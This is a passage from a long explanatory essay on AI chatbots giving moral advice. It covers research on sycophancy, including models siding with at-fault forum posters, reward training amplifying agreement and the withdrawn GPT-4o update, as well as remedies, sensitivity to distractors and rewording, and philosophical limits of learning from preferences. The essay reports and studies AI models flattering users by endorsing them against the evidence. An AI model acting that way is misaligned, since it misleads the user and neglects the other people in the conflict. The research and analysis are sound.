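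This is strong evidence that optimisation can amplify agreement, and that it can reduce agreement when the reward model favours corrections. The test didn't cover moral advice. Raters can mark down a pleasant mistake when they know the right answer to a factual question, but they have less information for judging advice about a quarrel when they have read only one side. Reward models might therefore favour agreement more often in personal conflicts, but that is a guess.

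The best-known evidence about product feedback comes from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after public complaints that it was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. The company is in a good position to know, but its explanation is a diagnosis after the event, not the result of a controlled experiment.

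Another reason to be wary of users' feedback is that users are rating replies about their own quarrels, while paid raters usually judge replies about strangers' quarrels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that people gave higher ratings to models that took their side in their own conflicts.

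### Does the flattery start before preference training?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual explanation starts too late in training. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of each copy's replies that were sycophantic, averaged across four of the ELEPHANT measures.

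| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example replies | After preference optimisation | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference optimisation. Yang and colleagues also ran two other benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points.

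This seriously weakens the case for blaming raters alone, but it doesn't rule out their influence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference optimisation. A small model can pick up raters' taste for agreement by imitating those models' replies, before any rater has compared its own. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the training data also scored higher than the rejected ones on a measure of sycophancy that Yang and colleagues derived from the models' internal activity. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

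Other studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early evidence of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which pretrained models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged, but did so after later training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, since pretrained models often produce garbled replies that are hard to score.

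Preference optimisation sometimes seems to make a model more sycophantic, but a model fine-tuned on flattering examples would probably be sycophantic even without it.

### Is the forum too harsh?

Whether a model agrees too much depends on how much agreement would be right. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this point in a letter to Science in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that optimising for users' satisfaction may bias models towards agreement, but doubts that highly rated online comments and expert answers capture how people deal with each other. Meng points out that people flatter their friends too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

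In a reply also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and sources of neutral opinion. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be neutral and objective. Their findings also held when they replaced the forum's verdicts with crowdworkers' verdicts. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

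People often take a quarrel to an outsider because their friends are biased, and they can still ring a friend if they want comfort. This is a good reason to use strangers' judgements. The forum also isn't especially harsh overall, since its most common verdict by far is that the poster was not at fault.

However, the comparison with at-fault posters makes people look stricter than they are. Cheng and colleagues selected posts on which the forum's verdict went against the author, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by construction. Readers are seldom unanimous, so some new readers of the same posts would side with the author. The gap between the models and ordinary readers is therefore probably smaller than 51 points. For the general requests for advice, the researchers avoided this problem by measuring how often people endorsed the user.

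ELEPHANT includes a test that depends less on the forum's standards. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They then asked each model to say only whether the narrator was at fault in each version. A model whose moral standards differ from the forum's might blame a different person, but it should blame the same person in both versions. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

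These results are hard to explain as a difference in values, but some of the 48% may not be flattery. The models had to choose between two answers and could not say that nobody was at fault, so a model that would otherwise have said so had to clear both narrators. Retelling a story also changes which details it includes and how sympathetic they sound. The researchers assume that people would back only one side, but someone who heard the two versions a month apart, each from the person concerned, might well back both. The tests ran between March and September 2025, and every model in them is now at least a year old.

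Meng also worries that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Support is often appropriate, and ELEPHANT notes that validation can be comforting or misleading depending on the context. But a reply can sympathise with someone without approving of what they did: "That sounds like an exhausting week, and I can see why you said no. She's probably hurt, though, so ring her." In the first Science experiment, a warm tone didn't significantly change people's judgements about who was right, while endorsement changed them a great deal. Developers should therefore worry more about the 51% of at-fault posters whom the models sided with than about the 72% of advice replies that validated someone's feelings.

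### Making models consider the other person

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter, but ELEPHANT found that this works badly. Models instructed to be less validating stopped validating even people who deserved it. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't help much, because the models then tended to apply the instruction to almost every question or almost none.

Rewriting the user's story in the third person before asking for a reply worked somewhat better. GPT-4o had validated at-fault posters 76 percentage points more often than people did, and the rewriting reduced this gap to 32 points. But GPT-4o still cleared both sides of a conflict in 35% of cases, down from 40%.

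Retraining had larger effects. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimisation, using pairs that favoured a validating reply only where people had given one. The model's rate of validating at-fault posters fell from 58 points above the human rate to slightly below it. The same approach failed to stop the model accepting users' framing. A model can learn to drop "your feelings are understandable" fairly easily, but to challenge a framing it has to work out which assumption in the user's story is doubtful.

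Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. To apply it, developers must be able to recognise unwarranted agreement. They can check whether a factual belief is false, but when two sisters quarrel, deciding whether a reply is wrong to agree with one of them requires answering the same moral question the model was supposed to answer.

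Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tried to address this by considering the views of people the user leaves out. Suppose you ask whether you were wrong to turn down your sister. The model first lists other people with a stake, such as your sister and her children. It then writes ten possible replies, some from their perspectives. A frozen copy of the model classifies each reply as endorsing you or pushing back, and predicts whether you and each of the others could accept that stance. Training then favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone would veto.

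With this method, the share of at-fault posters that the model cleared fell from 75.0% to 34.1%, and the share of conflicts in which it cleared both narrators fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. Endorsement of stated plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The training data came from a model with 8 billion parameters but also reduced sycophancy in a model with 32 billion.

The researchers also trained a model simply to be neutral, which was less successful. When a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, its reply validated his feelings and didn't mention the cheating. The reply from the model trained with simulated stakeholders described the cheating as a betrayal of trust.

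Preference optimisation doesn't have to produce flattery if the preferences aren't only the user's. But the stakeholders' preferences here are a language model's guesses, which may rest on stereotypes about what a sister or a boss would want. As a side effect of the method, some models also began to reply as if they were one of the stakeholders and described their own hurt feelings, until the researchers added another round of training to stop it.

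The more serious problem is that the trained model more often blamed posters whom the forum had cleared, though it was still more accurate overall than the alternatives the researchers tried. Telling someone who did nothing wrong to apologise is bad advice, especially if the other person has been bullying her.

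## Context, exceptions and irrelevant detail

A woman who asks whether she should apologise may mention the bullying only in passing. Even a model that never flatters its users will give her bad advice if it overlooks the bullying.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I came into the deli on Tuesday, in pouring rain, and went straight past five people to the counter. I'm diabetic and I'd started to shake, so I bought an orange juice. The man at the front was furious. Was I wrong?" A good answer involves four tasks.

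| Task | In this case |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant facts | She is diabetic and was shaking, and five people were waiting |
| Seeing whether the rule has an exception | Pushing in is usually unfair, but an urgent medical need can justify it |
| Ignoring what doesn't matter | The rain and the day of the week |
| Noticing what is missing | She doesn't mention whether she explained herself to anyone |

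If she had written "Is it OK to skip the queue if I'm diabetic and urgently need sugar?", she would have done most of the sorting of relevant from irrelevant detail herself, leaving only the exception to judge. Many tests use questions like this shorter one, including the test in which Delphi's builders added context to simple actions.

### Finding the facts that matter

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of AI systems skip moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out morally relevant facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise found, in a survey of 69 papers, that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios. In Kilov and colleagues' example, someone who comes across an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. They think people do this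 effortlessly, which is true when someone is injured but less true when a stranger on a train is tired, as John's example showed.

The researchers ran two experiments with six models. In the first, the models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 scenarios from published research. For each scenario, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgement and named any further information that would help. The researchers kept the best human answer to each scenario. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

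The second experiment used 12 scenarios based on unpublished stories, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. GPT-4o had rewritten the stories to remove morally loaded language, and the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant details. The researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers.

The table shows how often the judges would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the public's list. The percentages come from the researchers' Bradley–Terry estimates. "No clear difference" means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

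| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Claude went from slightly better than the human answers to clearly worse. In the new scenarios, Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. But three of the six models did about as well as people, and none differed clearly from them in explaining why the features mattered or reaching a conclusion.

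This is decent evidence that prepared scenarios make some models look better than they are. The exact reason is unclear because the second set of scenarios was unfamiliar and its moral clues were also harder to find. Some models may have done well in the first experiment partly because its scenarios were in their training data.

The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the judges, like raters in preference optimisation, may have missed a decisive fact. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have influenced the judges' choices. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill at this or that the judges didn't recognise it. A more direct test would hide a known decisive fact in a long story and check whether the answer uses it.

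### When a rule has an exception

A model that detects the woman's diabetes must still determine whether it excuses her. People accept many exceptions to the rule about queuing. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) suggest that you can probably skip the queue in a deli to replace a dropped spoon or ask for a glass of tap water. But you probably can't skip it to buy a fizzy drink, even if serving it takes no longer than pouring the water.

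To find out how people draw these distinctions, the researchers wrote 25 scenarios about queues at a deli, a bathroom and airport security. In each one, somebody has a reason to go first. Their flight leaves in 20 minutes, for example, or their baby is crying, or they are diabetic and urgently need sugar. The researchers analysed answers from 301 people, each of whom judged the scenarios for one location.

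Participants answered yes or no to whether skipping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the person who skipped, the first, middle and last people waiting, and everyone in the queue combined. Finally, they judged how likely the situation was, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation skipped the queue.

If participants had followed the rule "never push in", they would have rejected every case. A more flexible rule lets you go first unless you want what everyone else is queuing for. That rule would explain the answers about the spoon, but under it the diabetic customer would have to wait, because she wants to buy something. Neither rule fitted the answers, which varied by degrees from one scenario to the next.

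The rating about everyone doing the same had the strongest correlation with the verdicts. This question might matter because the queue would hardly slow down if everyone who urgently needed sugar went first, but there would be little point in queuing if everyone who wanted a drink did.

The correlation doesn't prove that people reason this way, because they may have chosen ratings to fit a verdict they had already reached. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts, and this made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the consequences when they judged, but we would also expect no difference if the ratings didn't influence the verdicts.

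The researchers modelled the judgements by extending conditional preference networks, which represent statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if we're having meat". Their version adds the facts of the scenario and people's ratings of it, so a preference for or against skipping the queue can depend on both.

One form of the model works roughly like a vote. Suppose a participant thinks the diabetic customer will slightly inconvenience the first person in the queue, barely affect the others, and set a harmless precedent. For each rating, the model checks whether most people who gave a similar rating in the same scenario said yes or no. If the majority said yes for five ratings and no for one, the model predicts that this participant will say yes. If the ratings are evenly split, the model uses the location to break the tie.

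The rating of how the queue-jumper herself would fare is excluded because it didn't seem to affect people's verdicts. That is surprising, since her need is her only excuse for jumping the queue. Perhaps people's answers to the question about everyone in her situation already reflected that need.

In a later version of the work, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted people's verdicts slightly better than XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, though they ran the competing methods on default settings.

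This test was much easier than judging a new exception. The model predicted new answers about the same 25 scenarios, and it cannot make a prediction about a particular excuse without data on that excuse. For example, it could not make a prediction about someone who skipped the queue because a lorry was towing her car. The model also received each participant's own ratings, so people had already done the difficult task of estimating how the act would affect everyone else.

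In 2022, Jin, Levine and colleagues introduced MoralExceptQA to test how language models handle exceptions to moral rules. Kilov and colleagues include it among the tests that use neatly prepared scenarios, so a model could do well on it without finding the relevant facts for itself. The models of 2022 are also long out of date, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

### Smells, weather and other distractions

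Users sometimes include irrelevant detail. The woman in the deli might have spent the previous three paragraphs complaining about a foul-smelling train. Shaw and colleagues tested whether material like this affects moral judgements. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. One pleasant text describes a quiet Saturday breakfast with a newspaper. An unpleasant one describes a drunk man outside a station who smells of urine and grabs your sleeve. They left out events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties.

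Each text came before a moral question, with the word "Later" in between. In one set of questions, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the better action.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
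| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Neutral text alone lowered Llama's figure by about 20 points, so most of its fall of about 30 points came from adding any text at all. Qwen3 is a clearer case of a response to unpleasantness, since only the unpleasant texts lowered its figure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, although its probability of choosing the worse action rose about sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%. Images had much smaller effects on the two models tested with them.

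The texts may not have been completely irrelevant. They addressed the model as "you", and the question was "Which of the following would you do?", so a model might treat this as a request to predict how somebody in a bad mood would behave. Qwen3's written reasoning sometimes included predictions of what a person was likely to do after such an experience. Answering with a prediction is still a serious fault in an adviser, but it's different from disgust making moral standards harsher.

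The direction of the effect also varied. Unpleasant text raised Qwen3's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong from 11.9% to 33.1%, but on posts from r/AmItheAsshole it lowered the probability of blaming the poster from 48.5% to 12.4%. Neutral text lowered that probability to 22.1%. Making the model uniformly a little more lenient therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances helped Qwen3 but not Llama or Gemma. Reasoning before answering seemed more promising, but the researchers tried it with only one small model. On 50 of the clear-cut questions with unpleasant text, it raised Qwen3's probability of the better action from 88.0% to 98.2%.

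### The same story told differently

Two people can also describe the same quarrel in different ways. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the posts. The researchers also varied the judging instructions on a smaller sample. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict.

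| What changed | Example | Verdicts altered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model judges the same post again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | The weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The forum's language | "AITA for…" becomes "Am I at fault for…" | 21.3% |
| The narrator | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| The order of the answer | The model explains before it gives a verdict | 22.8% |
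| The place of the instructions | They move to the system message, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
| The instructions themselves | The model sees only the post and replies freely | 55.0% |

Trivial details changed the models' answers no more than repeating the question did. Changes of viewpoint had a larger effect, but the posts were already in the first person, so the 21.3% came mainly from removing the forum's language. Switching to the third person as well added only six percentage points. The forum's format may prompt models to imitate its verdicts, which they may have seen in training, though the researchers didn't test this.

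Moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. When GPT-4.1 judged each post three times with nothing changed, its verdicts differed on only about 4% of posts. A model can therefore look reliable when researchers repeat a question, yet change its verdict when a developer puts the same words in a different place.

The last row is probably the most important for ordinary users, because people who want advice seldom supply a list of verdicts. The models put sole blame on the narrator 38.2% of the time with the standard instructions and 9.2% of the time without them. The researchers used another model to sort the free replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame. Sorting error may therefore account for some of the 55%,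 but it's unlikely to explain a fourfold drop in blame.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. In the earlier tests of sycophancy, retelling a story in the third person made GPT-4o less flattering. If two versions contain the same facts but get opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the case is close enough that both are defensible. Many of the changes occurred in close cases. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that everyone was at fault changed 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other party was at fault.

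Some of the rewrites also added evidence. In one post, a man wondered whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given her anxiety. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. On average, remarks like this slightly increased blame, so the models weren't simply agreeing with the narrator. A human reader might also think worse of a man who showed no doubt. That would be reasonable up to a point, because his attitude is some evidence of how he treats her, though not much evidence of what he did.

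Changing an option's label should not change a moral judgement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars, based on the Moral Machine. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could make a chatbot choose differently. Before researchers conclude that a model values passengers over pedestrians, they should check that its preference stays the same when the labels change.

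But consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that answered "not at fault" to every post would pass all of these tests and still be useless as a judge.

### Are people any steadier?

People's moral behaviour can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Critics dispute how much these experiments show. The experiments also measured helping, whereas the models chose between written options, and no people took the distractor test itself.

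People did not judge van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts either. The closest comparison in the evidence so far is the kidney study, in which participants departed from their usual answer to controversial questions 10–18% of the time. The four models gave inconsistent judgements on about 4–13% of unaltered posts when the same post was repeated. These figures are similar, but the comparison is rough because the questions were so different. It also covers only repeated questions, so it does not show how often people would change their minds if the forum's language were removed from a story.

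A more direct comparison is available for two other biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models tend to favour inaction over action, and to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation is logically the same. For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers "no" to both "May I ignore my boss's call?" and "Do I have to answer my boss's call?" The underlying study, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), states its conclusion in its title. On this evidence, it would be wrong to dismiss such biases as merely copied from humans.

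Even where a model is at least as steady as a person, its mistakes may matter more. If a friend gives you odd advice because she had a horrible train journey, you can ask another friend, who probably won't make the same mistake. A popular model can repeat its mistake for everyone who phrases a question in a certain way. But a model is much easier to question repeatedly. Developers could give it several versions of the same story and warn the user if the verdicts differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewrites were more likely to change a model's verdicts when its verdicts on the original post already varied, so asking the same question several times would catch some of the fragile cases.

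Some evidence suggests that more capable models are steadier. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) tested 24 models on 70 ethical scenarios and found that larger ones were generally more consistent. GPT-4.1 also resisted distractors much better than the three small models. But among the small models, size didn't consistently help, and four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered how they asked for a verdict.

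All the models named in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. None of the experiments compares several generations of one family of large models, so the results don't show how much the models of 2026 have improved.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

Most of these tests assume that the story contains enough information for a verdict. But a good adviser might want to know whether the woman in the deli asked the man at the front if she could go first or elbowed him aside.

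When Kilov and colleagues asked models what further information would be relevant, the models did fairly well. In the published scenarios, four of the six gave better answers than people did. In the new ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash still did notably better than people, although it was worse at finding the relevant facts already in the story. But the researchers had told every model to look for missing information, and in ordinary use a model has to recognise on its own when it needs more information.

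In the distractor study, Shaw and colleagues included INFO, the forum's request for more information, among the verdicts the models could give on forum posts. Without distractors, all four models gave INFO an average probability that rounded to 0.00%. The forum's readers do choose it, though rarely.

The format of the question may be partly responsible. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, 21% of the free-form replies to unaltered posts gave no verdict, compared with at most 2% when the models were told to choose one. Some of the replies without a verdict may have been sensibly cautious, but others offered only practical advice, and a model can avoid a verdict without asking for the fact that would settle it.

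In 2023, Pyatkin and colleagues published ClarifyDelphi, an early attempt to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. They used reinforcement learning to reward questions whose answers could change the moral verdict. For the woman in the deli, "Did you explain that it was an emergency?" could be a useful question, whereas "What kind of juice did you buy?" probably wouldn't be.

This is a sensible way to choose questions, but it only works if the verdicts depend on the right facts. If a model would excuse the woman whether she asked politely or shoved someone, the method would not lead it to ask which she did. Ordinary preference optimisation could also discourage useful questions if raters prefer an immediate answer. Sometimes they will be right, as when the woman writes from the doorway of the deli, still shaking, and the chatbot should tell her to get some sugar before asking how she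 behaved.

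## Philosophical arguments about what preferences and labels can show

Many of the faults in these experiments could be temporary. A newer model may respond to a decisive fact in the middle of a long message, and better-paid raters may read more carefully. But some philosophical objections would apply even to a model that predicted people's verdicts and preferences perfectly. They concern whether verdicts and preferences are the right things to predict, and whether anyone could learn morality from a finite number of them.

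### Preferring is not judging

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values. Applied to moral advice, the argument goes like this:

1. A recorded preference shows only that someone ranked one option above another.
2. The ranking may reflect a disposition to choose that option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered.
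3. It is good evidence about morality only if it reflects a judgement made for moral reasons.
4. The record doesn't show what it reflects or what the reasons were.
5. So a model can fit the record perfectly without responding to moral reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that we can't expect to extend people's preferences to new options in ways they would endorse unless we know why they have those preferences. Suppose three raters prefer the reply that tells a woman she doesn't have to look after her sister's children. One thinks that tired people are entitled to refuse, another likes short replies, and the third has just turned down his own brother. Their choices look identical in the data, but if the sister were going into hospital, the first rater might change her mind, while the second would still pick whichever reply was shorter.

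Philosophers call "better" a thin concept, because it evaluates something without describing it. "Rude", "honest" and "kind" are thick concepts, which both evaluate and describe. In this respect Delphi's labels contain more information than comparisons do, because "It's rude" at least indicates what sort of fault the annotator saw.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. People evaluate the options by several separate values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. Only the decision ends up in the data. Sometimes people can't weigh the values against each other. You might be unable to say, for example, whether it would be better to help your sister on Saturday or visit your father in hospital. A small improvement to one option, such as free parking at the hospital, often wouldn't settle the matter, as it should if the two were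 exactly equal. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because two options with equal scores stop being equal as soon as one improves slightly. Training can then amplify a tiny difference into a firm recommendation, when a good adviser would say that neither choice is clearly better.

One reply is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew more and thought harder. This addresses the case of the hospital technician who likes being told that he has earned his rest. If somebody reminded him that he was on the emergency rota, he would presumably prefer to be told to call back.

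Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. People's values can also drift, change by choice, or adapt to oppressive surroundings. The new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones, so somebody has to decide which set counts. Information doesn't make people less selfish either. A man who bullies his sister may know how she feels and still prefer the reply that takes his side. We could ask what he would prefer if he were fair-minded, but that standard of fairness wouldn't come from his preferences.

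Asking people for moral judgements directly is simpler, but the wording of the question matters a great deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence that a company should offer the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers often already ask raters for judgements, such as how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful. These answers assess how good something is as a reply, so "preference" is a misleading name for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather developers openly aimed at a standard suited to the system's role. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what you want, leaves hard choices to you, and respects other people's values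 as well as yours.

This answers much of the objection. If raters apply a moral standard, their choices are evidence about that standard, and a model may learn it. But people asked about fairness may respond to something else. In the experiments on sycophancy, many participants described the models that flattered them as fair or objective. A good fit to people's choices is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to moral reasons, even when the question was a moral one. The argument doesn't show how often preferences and moral reasons diverge, which is an empirical question.

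### From what people say to what is right

Even if everyone answers sincerely, the moral judgements developers collect are facts about the people who gave them, and sincere people can be wrong, sometimes nearly all at once. Inferring "this is right" from "most people say this is right" requires the further premise that these people are reliable about this kind of question, which the data don't supply. Talat and colleagues objected to Delphi on similar grounds.

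The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) counts an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore among the most influential against defining moral words in purely factual terms. Applied to annotators, the argument is that "right" can't just mean "approved by most annotators", because we can sensibly ask whether something most annotators approve of is right.

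But where else could we start, if not from people's judgements? Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed to start from some of them and to be choosy about which. He compared ethics to inductive logic, where we find principles for weighing evidence by examining how careful people weigh it. His first step is to pick out competent judges, who have four characteristics:

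- They are at least normally intelligent.
- They know ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case.
- They are reasonable. They follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own biases.
- They understand the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and give each the care they would give it if it were their own.

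Rawls deliberately left people's moral opinions out of his criteria for competence. It would be circular to call people competent because they accept a principle, and then accept the principle because competent people do. He also refused to define competence by race or class.

Many crowdworkers probably meet this standard, but agreeing to do a small paid task online doesn't show that someone does. An annotator who knows nothing about Indian manners isn't competent to judge whether eating with the left hand is rude in India, however fair-minded she is. A chatbot user knows far more about her own quarrel than an annotator could, but will find it hard to care about the other side's interests as if they were hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention selecting annotators who would be most directly affected by a potential harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. That would help with the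 last characteristic, but they may find it harder to be impartial.

The next step is to select judgements, since even competent judges sometimes judge poorly. Rawls set seven conditions for what he called considered judgements. The table applies them to a crowdworker labelling a one-line description and a chatbot user rating advice about her own quarrel.

| Condition | Crowdworker | Chatbot user |
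|---|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for judging one way or the other | Usually met | Not met, since she may have to apologise |
| The judge has nothing to gain personally | Usually met | Not met, since she would like to be in the right |
| The conflict is real, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult | Usually ordinary, but often hypothetical | Usually met |
| Someone has looked into the facts carefully and heard all sides | Not met | Not met, since only she has spoken |
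| The judge feels certain | Unknown from a bare label | Unknown from a bare rating |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times | Unknown unless several people judge the case more than once | Unknown, since only she rates the reply |
| The judge isn't consciously applying a system of ethical principles | Probably met | Probably met |

Readers of r/AmItheAsshole do better than either. They have no stake in the quarrel, the case is usually real, and they can read a full account of it. But they get only one side, which is a serious problem when they are judging who was to blame.

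Paid raters may fail the last condition if they follow detailed ethical instructions. Rawls included it because he wanted to use the judgements to test principles. If raters mark a reply down to follow the developers' guidelines, their ratings can't be used as evidence that the guidelines are right.

The conditions would also rule out some well-known data. Rawls excluded all hypothetical cases, so none of the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions would qualify. The controversial choices about kidney patients would fail for the same reason, and also because they are unstable. Rawls preferred familiar problems because people have had a chance to think about them, which is a good argument for studying everyday cases.

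Rawls wanted to find a small set of principles that would lead a competent person, case by case, to the same verdicts as the considered judgements. He called this an explication. Its principles must be ones that an ordinary person can understand and apply, so a model like Delphi, with billions of parameters, doesn't qualify, however accurate its predictions are.

Matching the judgements is only the first of four tests for a principle. Competent judges must also be able to accept it after open discussion, and it should help to settle questions that had puzzled them. Finally, it should sometimes prevail over a judgement that conflicts with it. Rawls gives the example of the rule that we shouldn't condemn people for characteristics they would still have had if they had chosen otherwise. Competent people often break this rule when they judge someone's character, but when somebody points out the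 conflict, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the judgement.

Rawls later developed this back-and-forth into the idea of reflective equilibrium, a state in which your principles and your judgements about cases support each other because you have revised both. Suppose you think you may ignore your boss's calls on holiday, on the principle that employers have no claim on your free time. You still think you should answer if the office floods, so you weaken the principle to allow for emergencies. Later a junior colleague ignores your call while she is on holiday, and you are annoyed. The principle implies that she did nothing wrong, and this time you keep it and drop your judgement that she should have answered.

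When a model's prediction differs from the label, ordinary training changes the model and leaves the label alone. People can revise the labels by hand. Delphi's builders did something similar when they measured its outputs against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected new labels where it did badly. But the researchers, rather than the training algorithm, decided that the principle should take precedence.

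Makin (2012) criticises a method related to reflective equilibrium, in which we confirm moral principles by their fit with our intuitions about cases and then use those principles to overturn the intuitions that don't fit. One worry about reflective equilibrium is that people who start with similar prejudices could reach an equilibrium that includes those prejudices. Open discussion with people who have different experiences makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

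Rawls gives a good reason to treat people's judgements as evidence about what is right, so dismissing labelled data as mere opinion would be a mistake. But his reason applies to judgements made with care, knowledge and impartiality. It gives little support for relying on a one-line label, and less for relying on a user's rating of a reply that says she was right.

### Can moral knowledge be written down?

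Rawls hoped to find principles behind good judgement, but the philosopher John McDowell doubted that they exist. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts from the idea that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require. This takes more than a tendency to be gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, even though respecting it will upset the person in front of you. A kind person has to see that, so genuine kindness also requires a sense of fairness.

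McDowell argues that if a person with reliable moral judgement tried to write down what she knows as rules, however subtle, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because the rules never captured what she thought. If he is right, her reliable judgements can't come from applying a set of rules. She can teach other people only through rough generalisations and examples that end in "and so on", and she depends on them to see how to continue.

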